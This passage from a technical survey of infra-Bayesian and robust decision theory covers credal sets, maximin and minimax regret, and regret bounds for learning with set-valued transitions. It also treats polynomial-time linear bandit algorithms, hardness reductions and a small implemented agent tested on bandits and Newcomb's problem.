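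The guarantee is less clear for hypotheses with missing probability, because the true distribution is no longer either inside or outside the set. Gelb treats these hypotheses as fuzzy sets, to which a distribution can partly belong. The membership of a distribution μ is the largest number p for which pμ is in the supracontribution. The expected loss under μ is therefore at most 1/p times the worst-case loss of the hypothesis. Full membership (p = 1) gives the usual guarantee, and membership 1/2 doubles the bound.

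Critics often object that planning for the worst case is absurd, since one might always have a stroke in the next few seconds. Kosoy answers that the learner has a prior over hypotheses, and one of these can put an upper bound on the probability of a stroke, which the learner can come to rely on.

Her answer does not cover disasters that the learner could make less severe by giving something up. Suppose an unseen enemy could turn any available energy against the learner, so that burning the energy would be a precaution. If ordinary behaviour is worth 1 in a normal world and 0 in the enemy's, and burning the energy is worth 0.4 in both, the learner behaves normally only if its prior gives the normal world a probability above 0.4. Diffractor makes the same kind of comparison in replying to this objection, and concedes that the outcome depends on the prior, as it would for a Bayesian.

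Another reader described a sequence in which every even bit comes from a fair coin and another agent chooses the odd bits, perhaps with a slight preference for 1. A cautious person might bet a little on 1. With a credal set and a payoff linear in money, the value of a bet is proportional to its size, so the maximin choice is to bet everything or nothing. Kosoy notes that intermediate bets can be optimal under more general hypotheses with offsets. Diffractor would instead add a second hypothesis in which the odd bits are partly predictable. The learner would then bet occasionally and stop if it kept losing.

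Others would replace maximin, for example by keeping every undominated policy or by minimising the largest regret. *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* extends dynamically consistent updating to several such rules, including minimax regret with a set of distributions. Kosoy objects that minimax regret works badly with learning, because no learner facing an adversary can keep its regret low in general decision processes without an impractical amount of data. She adds that minimax regret reduces to maximin if hypotheses may depend on the payoffs.

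Offsets make the reduction easy to see. If each member of the set has an offset equal to minus the best total available under it, then the value of a policy under that member is minus the policy's regret. For the machine with a survival probability between 0.8 and 0.9, the best totals at 0.8 and 0.9 are 4.14 and 5.26, so the offsets are −4.14 and −5.26.

| Policy | Value at 0.8 | Value at 0.9 | Worst case |
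|---|---|---|---|
| Run every day | 3.57 − 4.14 = −0.57 | 5.26 − 5.26 = 0 | −0.57 |
| Service every day | 4.14 − 4.14 = 0 | 4.14 − 5.26 = −1.12 | −1.12 |

Of these two policies, maximin now selects running the machine, as minimax regret does. Only the offsets changed the decision, since the set of survival probabilities is the same as before.

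## 2013 to 2026: learning an environment with set-valued transitions

A max-min planner starts from the credal sets and looks for the best policy. Even when the sets come from data, as Iyengar's did, the data are collected before planning begins. Lim, Xu and Mannor (2013), in *Reinforcement Learning in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, asked how to act while still learning the sets. In the journal version, Lim and colleagues point out that the usual approach relies on "pre-defined" sets and leaves largely open how to find them.

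Infra-Bayesian learning theory studies the same question for a class of hypotheses, each of which assigns a credal set over outcomes to every action. One hypothesis is true, but the learner does not know which. On every round, nature picks a distribution from the set that the true hypothesis assigns to the chosen action. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, give the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities are a fairly good description of its own movements and the objects it handles. People are harder to predict because they may react to what the robot did earlier, so it can only hope to learn a set of distributions for them.

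### What to compare the learner with

Write V* for the maximin value of the true hypothesis, the reward per round that its best action guarantees. The learner's regret over T rounds is the shortfall from T times this value:

$$R_T = T\,V^{*}-E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big].$$

A learner succeeds if its regret grows more slowly than T, whichever hypothesis is true and however nature chooses. Its average reward then approaches or exceeds V*.

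For example, two slot machines pay 1 or nothing. The first pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and both probabilities may change on every round. Here V* is 0.4. If the learner plays the second machine 1,000 times and nature keeps its probability at 0.6, the learner earns about 600 and its regret is about −200. Appel and Kosoy note that several hypotheses can be true at once, and that low regret on all of them means earning an average close to or above the highest V* among them. If the class also contains the hypothesis that the first machine pays with probability at least 0.6, and this is true, the learner's average must approach or exceed 0.6.

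The more common benchmark in adversarial learning is the best fixed policy in hindsight. A learner can match it in a bandit with a few arms, but *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) shows that this becomes statistically hard when decisions come in sequence and the opponent's actions are invisible. In a combination lock, for example, each episode has 20 decisions with two options each, and the learner gets a reward of 1 at the end if all 20 match a secret code. If the state records only the step number, a supra-MDP describes the lock with a final credal set that allows any probability of reward. The maximin value is 0, while the best policy in hindsight gets 1 per episode. There are 1,048,576 codes and each failure rules out one, so a learner needs about half a million episodes on average to find the right one. Every extra decision doubles that number.

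The same learner has no regret from the start when measured against the maximin value. This benchmark is lenient here, since a learner whose hypotheses do not mention codes may count as successful without ever opening the lock.

### Opponents whose moves the learner cannot see

In Lim, Xu and Mannor's model, some state-action pairs have arbitrary transitions and the rest have fixed probabilities, and the learner does not know which are which. Appel and Kosoy call this a very narrow special case of their own framework, because each credal set is either a single distribution or a set the learner already knows. The learner only has to sort the pairs into these two types and estimate the fixed probabilities.

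Data can reveal the type. A machine that survives 90 of its first 100 days and 50 of the next 100 almost certainly has no fixed survival probability, so the learner should fall back on the known set. If nature behaves as if the probability were fixed, the learner cannot detect it, but relying on the estimate does no harm as long as that behavior continues. Lim and colleagues prove regret bounds similar to those for a purely stochastic process.

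Tian and colleagues allow more general sets, because their games include supra-MDPs, with nature as the unseen opponent. The process restarts after every episode of H steps. After K episodes, their algorithm's regret against the maximin value is at most of order K^(2/3), which to their knowledge was the first bound for this setting that grows more slowly than K. The bound does not depend on how many moves the opponent has, which matters for supra-MDPs whose credal sets have many extreme points. *Crisp Supra-Decision Processes* describes the algorithm as computationally efficient.

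Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) dropped the states and made the hypotheses more general. Each hypothesis is a point in a Z-dimensional vector space and determines linear equations that each arm's expected outcome must satisfy. The learner can therefore generalise from arms it has tried to arms it has not. Kosoy proved that regret grows as √T, with a factor of Z².

### The decision-estimation coefficient

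Appel and Kosoy's framework covers both cases, because an "action" can be a policy for a whole episode and its "outcome" can be the resulting sequence of states and rewards. Their main tool is the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced in 2021 for hypotheses with single distributions. It measures how well a learner can earn reward and test hypotheses at the same time.

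On each round the learner has an estimate M̄, which gives a distribution over outcomes for every action a, and chooses its action at random from a distribution p. One version of the coefficient is

$$\mathrm{dec}_{\gamma}(\bar M)=\min_{p}\max_{M}\Big[V_M-E_{a\sim p}\,f^{\bar M}(a)-\gamma\,E_{a\sim p}\,D^2\big(\bar M(a)\to M(a)\big)\Big].$$

Here V_M is the maximin value of hypothesis M, and f^M̄(a) is the reward that the estimate predicts for action a. The last term is the squared distance from the estimate to the nearest member of M's credal set, where the squared distance between distributions μ and ν is 1 minus the sum of √(μ(o)ν(o)) over the outcomes o. The first two terms measure how much reward the learner gives up if M is true, and the last measures how strongly its actions would test M. The constant γ sets the relative weight of the two. A hypothesis is dangerous only if its guaranteed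 reward is well above what the learner expects to earn and the learner's actions would not test it.

The distance is one-sided and equals zero whenever the estimate lies inside M's set, because outcomes drawn from a member of the set can never be evidence against M.

Suppose the estimate gives arm 1 a 0.5 chance of paying 1 and arm 2 a 0.4 chance. Hypothesis A says that arm 1 pays with probability at least 0.5 and puts no constraint on arm 2. Hypothesis B says that arm 2 pays with probability at least 0.8 and puts no constraint on arm 1. The estimate fits A. The learner can test B only by pulling arm 2, and the squared Hellinger distance from 0.4 to 0.8 is 0.088. If the learner pulls arm 2 with probability p, the bracket is 0.1p for A and 0.3 + 0.1p − 0.088γp for B. With γ = 10, the two are equal at p = 0.34, which minimizes the larger of them and gives a coefficient of 0.034. So the learner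 pulls the apparently worse arm about a third of the time, until the results rule out B or confirm it.

For larger γ the coefficient in this example is about 0.34/γ. The regret per round is roughly the coefficient plus γ times the average squared error of the estimates. If that error is ε², the best γ gives a regret of about 1.17ε per round. Good estimators keep the total squared error nearly constant as the number of rounds T grows, so ε shrinks as 1/√T and the total regret grows as √T.

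When the coefficient shrinks more slowly, Appel and Kosoy's upper and lower bounds on regret differ. If it is proportional to √ε, the upper bound is about T^(3/4) and the lower bound about T^(1/2). The bounds still show that regret can be held to a power of T with exponent below 1 when the coefficient falls at least as fast as some power of ε and good estimates are available. No algorithm achieves this when the coefficient falls more slowly than every power of ε.

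### Estimates from a betting market

The learner also needs estimates that stay close to the true hypothesis's sets. Appel and Kosoy obtain them from an imaginary market in which each hypothesis has a bettor with some money. The algorithm chooses its prediction so that the bettors' total money stays the same whatever happens. The bettor for a true hypothesis profits on average whenever the prediction falls outside its set. Its wealth can never exceed the total, which limits how much error the predictions can accumulate. With 1,000 hypotheses, the total squared error stays below 14.5 with probability 99.9%, however many rounds there are.

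Accuracy in this sense does not stop the learner from overestimating its reward. Suppose an arm's mean reward is at least 0.7 under the true hypothesis and is actually 0.8, but the algorithm keeps predicting 0.9. Every prediction is inside the set, yet the reward averages 0.1 less than predicted. When hypotheses are single distributions, an accurate estimate cannot overstate the reward in this way. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor who profits when predictions are too high, which keeps the total overestimate to the order of √T.

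For Kosoy's linear bandits, the new method reduces the factor Z² to Z, which matches the classical dependence on dimension. For supra-MDPs, the class of hypotheses has infinitely many dimensions, because the credal sets can have any shape. Appel and Kosoy get round this by replacing every hypothesis with a simpler one that specifies one recommended action for each state and step. For that action, it requires only that the expected reward plus the expected value of the next state be at least some number. All other actions may lead to anything. If the values are the max-min values, this inequality is enough to guarantee the policy's reward through the Bellman equation, so the learner can ignore the rest of each credal set.

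### Episodes needed in practice

With S states, A actions, H steps per episode and T episodes, the two regret bounds, leaving out constants and logarithms, are:

- Tian and colleagues: H²(SAT²)^(1/3);
- Appel and Kosoy: H√(S³AT).

The formulas scale rewards differently. Appel and Kosoy in effect limit the total reward of an episode to 1, and they say one of the two factors of H in the older bound is there because that bound lacks this limit. The table gives the regret per episode for 5 states, 4 actions and 10 steps.

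| Episodes | Tian, as published | Tian, rescaled to rewards of at most 1 | Appel and Kosoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 12.6 | 1.26 | 2.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.71 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.58 | 0.058 | 0.022 |

On a common scale, the newer bound is better than the older one only after S⁷A episodes, which is 312,500 here and 40 million with ten states. It looks far better in every row only because the rows don't use a common scale. At 10,000 episodes neither bound guarantees anything, because both exceed the most a learner can lose, about 1 per episode. Appel and Kosoy claim an improvement only for large T, and their algorithm is not computationally efficient.

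Two papers from 2026 also study games with an unseen opponent. *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (2026) uses a stricter benchmark, which equals the best policy in hindsight if the opponent never changes its policy. The combination lock does not count as such an opponent, because it responds to earlier actions in the episode. If the opponent switches policy L times in K episodes, the regret is at most of the order √(LK), and it is never worse than K^(2/3). With a million episodes and four switches, √(LK) is 2,000 and K^(2/3) is 10,000. *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) removes the dependence on switches, with a bound of H^(3/2)S√(AK) against any opponent. This bound grows in proportion to the number of states, whereas Appel and Kosoy's grows as its 3/2 power. Appel and Kosoy, and also Gelb, had left open whether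 a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve √T regret in this setting. A regret bound alone does not answer that, because it puts no limit on running time.

### A polynomial-time learner for linear bandits

Kosoy and Pathak study running time in a simpler setting without states. The arm x and the outcome y are points in two balls, and the reward is linear in both. A hypothesis is a system of linear equations relating the expected outcome to the arm. The solutions must cut through the outcome ball at a clear angle. If they only touched it, small errors in the equations could greatly change the set of possible outcomes.

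For example, let the arm x lie between −1 and 1, let the outcome (y₁, y₂) lie in the unit disc, and let the reward be y₁ + y₂. Each hypothesis sets the expected value of y₁ to θx for some θ between −0.8 and 0.8, and nature chooses y₂ freely. If θ = 0.8, the worst outcome for arm x has y₂ = −√(1 − 0.64x²). The best arm is x = 1, where the worst-case expected reward is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2.

The first of their two algorithms works in blocks of n rounds:

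1. Write each arm and outcome as one vector, w = (1, x, y₁, y₂). Whatever nature does, the expected vector satisfies y₁ = θx, so it lies in a fixed subspace that the learner does not know.
2. Start with a tiny ball around the origin, of radius 1/√n. It will grow into an ellipsoid that covers the directions seen so far.
3. For every arm, treat an outcome as possible if its vector lies in the ellipsoid. If some arm has no possible outcome, play that arm. Otherwise play the arm whose worst possible outcome gives the highest reward.
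4. After n rounds with the same arm, average the outcomes. If the average's vector lies outside the ellipsoid, stretch the ellipsoid to include it. Otherwise leave it alone.

In matrix form, the ellipsoid contains every u with uᵀV⁻¹u ≤ 1, and stretching it adds wwᵀ to V.

Suppose that θ = 0.8, nature always chooses y₂ = −0.6, and noise is negligible. No arm has a possible outcome at first, so the learner might play x = 1 and get an average outcome of (0.8, −0.6). The ellipsoid becomes long and thin in the direction of that vector, and distant arms still have no possible outcome. The learner might next play x = −1 and get an average outcome of (−0.8, −0.6). Mixtures of the two vectors now give every arm a possible outcome close to (0.8x, −0.6). The worst-case reward is highest at x = 1, so the learner stays there and earns 0.2 per round. If nature switches to y₂ = 0.6, the reward rises to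 1.4, the ellipsoid stretches again, and x = 1 remains the best arm.

The learner never finds out everything nature could do, and it does not need to. A small ellipsoid leaves out some bad outcomes, so the scores tend to be too high. But if an arm earns less than its score, the average outcome must lie outside the ellipsoid, and the learner corrects the ellipsoid.

Each stretch increases the ellipsoid's volume by a factor of at least √2, and its final size is limited, so the number of stretches grows only logarithmically with n. A block of n rounds without a stretch adds about √n to the regret, because the average of n outcomes has an error of about 1/√n per round. Total regret over T rounds is therefore about n log n + T/√n, which is smallest when n is near T^(2/3), or 10,000 rounds per block when T is a million.

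The second algorithm can end a block early. It considers every outcome in the ball but adds a penalty, λ times uᵀV⁻¹u, for an outcome whose vector u lies far out relative to the ellipsoid. It plays the arm with the highest penalised worst case. After every round it recomputes the average, and it ends the block once the number of rounds times uᵀV⁻¹u for the average reaches 1. A block therefore ends within a few rounds if the average is surprising and lasts longer if it is not. The total regret is about λ for each of the roughly log T blocks, plus about 1/λ for each round. With λ = √T, the regret grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors. No learner can improve on the √T rate, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case in which the minimum regret already grows as √T.

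Choosing an arm means finding a maximum over arms of a minimum over outcomes. Convex duality turns the inner minimum into a maximum, which leaves a single maximisation over the arm and some auxiliary variables. The objective multiplies the arm by the auxiliary variables, so the problem is not convex. But it has only six quadratic constraints in any dimension, and an algorithm by Daniel Bienstock solves such problems to high accuracy in polynomial time.

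The theorem concerns rates of growth, and its constants are large. For the two-dimensional example above, the explicit bound stays above the largest possible loss until the learner has played more than a trillion rounds. The learner in the example, however, found the best arm after two blocks. Kosoy and Pathak report no experiments, so the algorithm's practical performance is unknown. They credit the AI model GPT-6 Astra, working from their notes, with improving the bound from T^(2/3) to √T.

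### Small changes that make learning hard

Kosoy and Pathak count a learner as efficient if it runs in polynomial time and its regret is at most a polynomial in the problem's size times T raised to a fixed exponent below 1. Requiring only that regret grow more slowly than T would be too weak, because a slow learner could postpone its long computations until T was large enough for them to count as polynomial.

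With finitely many arms, an existing algorithm for adversarial bandits, Exp3, is efficient. The same holds if the arms form a simplex, because its corners can serve as the arms. Four other changes to the linear setting make efficient learning impossible unless some NP-complete problems have fast (possibly randomised) algorithms:

| Change | Problem it can encode |
|---|---|
| Outcomes in a simplex instead of a ball | Splitting a graph to cut the most edges |
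| Arms in a polytope, such as a cube | Splitting a graph to cut the most edges |
| Equations whose outcome coefficients depend on the arm | Finding the largest fully connected group in a graph |
| Finite arm and hypothesis sets with a reward that multiplies arm and outcome | Finding a fully connected group of a given size |

The cube is the easiest to follow. An arm gives each vertex i of a graph a coordinate xᵢ between −1 and 1. An outcome has one coordinate for each edge and an extra coordinate s, which is the reward. The equations set the coordinate for the edge between i and j to a small constant times xᵢ − xⱼ. Outcomes must lie in the unit ball, so the longer the edge part is, the less negative nature can make s. The learner therefore wants xᵢ and xⱼ far apart on as many edges as possible. The best arm is a corner of the cube, where every coordinate is 1 or −1, and it splits the vertices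 into the two groups with the most edges between them. For a triangle, any split that cuts two of the three edges is best. With n vertices, the cube has 2ⁿ corners, though only 2n faces.

In the first three cases, finding the best arm is hard even when the learner knows the hypothesis. In the fourth, the hidden hypothesis is a group U of k vertices, and the learner names a group of k vertices on each round. It then sees a graph in which all members of U are connected to one another, and its reward is the share of pairs in its own group that are connected. Planning is easy, because a learner that knew U would name it. But nature can show the same graph every time, and a learner with low regret would then have to find a fully connected group in it. So an efficient planner does not guarantee an efficient learner.

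### An agent that runs

In May 2026, Aryal and colleagues built a working agent for problems without states. It stores its beliefs as a finite list of measures with offsets, keeping only the extreme points that can determine a worst case. Updating never creates new extreme points, so the list does not grow. The agent averages over hypotheses that have prior probabilities and takes the worst case over the rest. Each round, it evaluates a grid of candidate policies, some randomised, samples an action from the best, and updates.

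With a single measure, the agent should behave as a Bayesian. In four two-armed bandit problems, its choices and regret exactly matched those of a Bayesian agent given the same prior and random seeds.

The next test used the two machines with probabilities of 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.4 to 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always plays the second, whose probability is at least 0.4. Each Bayesian agent in the comparison was certain that the probabilities lay at one corner of the allowed region, and some of them chose the first machine. In the worst case, the first machine yields 0.5 less per round than the second, while the second yields at most 0.3 less than the first. Aryal and colleagues concede that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose the second machine, so the test shows only that a Bayesian's choice depends on the prior.

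In the third test, the agent must learn which of two arms is more likely to give a reward of 1. The probability is 0.7 for one arm and 0.3 for the other. In risky worlds, the 0.7 arm is a trap that sometimes loses the agent 1,000. The published regrets, which measure the shortfall from the best policy for the actual world, imply a 1% chance of this loss per pull and runs of 100 rounds. The infra-Bayesian agent takes the worst case over safe and risky worlds, while the Bayesian agents assign a probability to the world being risky.

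| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

In risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian agent with the right prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, its caution led it to choose the worse arm in about 99 rounds out of 100. Bayesian agents that used Thompson sampling, drawing a hypothesis from their current beliefs and acting as if it were true, had similar results to the greedy Bayesian agents in the table.

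Aryal and colleagues note that their agent's regret still grows linearly with time. Much of this comes from measuring regret against the best policy for the actual world. In a safe world the agent earns about 0.3 per round, close to the most any policy can guarantee when the better arm may be a trap, so its regret against the maximin value is small.

The last test was a version of Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box, $10 or nothing in the other, and a predictor that is right with probability α. Always taking one box earns $10α on average, and always taking both earns $(10(1 − α) + 1), so one box is better when α is above 0.55. At α = 0.9 the averages are $9 and $2. The agent chose the better policy at every accuracy tested. It was given the payoffs, the accuracy and the way the prediction depends on its policy, so it had nothing to learn. The worst-case rule played no part, and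 any agent that maximised expected reward over policies with the same information would have chosen the same way.

The agent handles only finitely many outcomes and small sets of hypotheses. In the third test, the prior and the list of possible worlds mostly served the function that a credal set over transitions would serve in a supra-MDP. To make decisions with several steps, the agent would have to plan with such sets. Aryal and colleagues say that some of their planned extensions are already under way.
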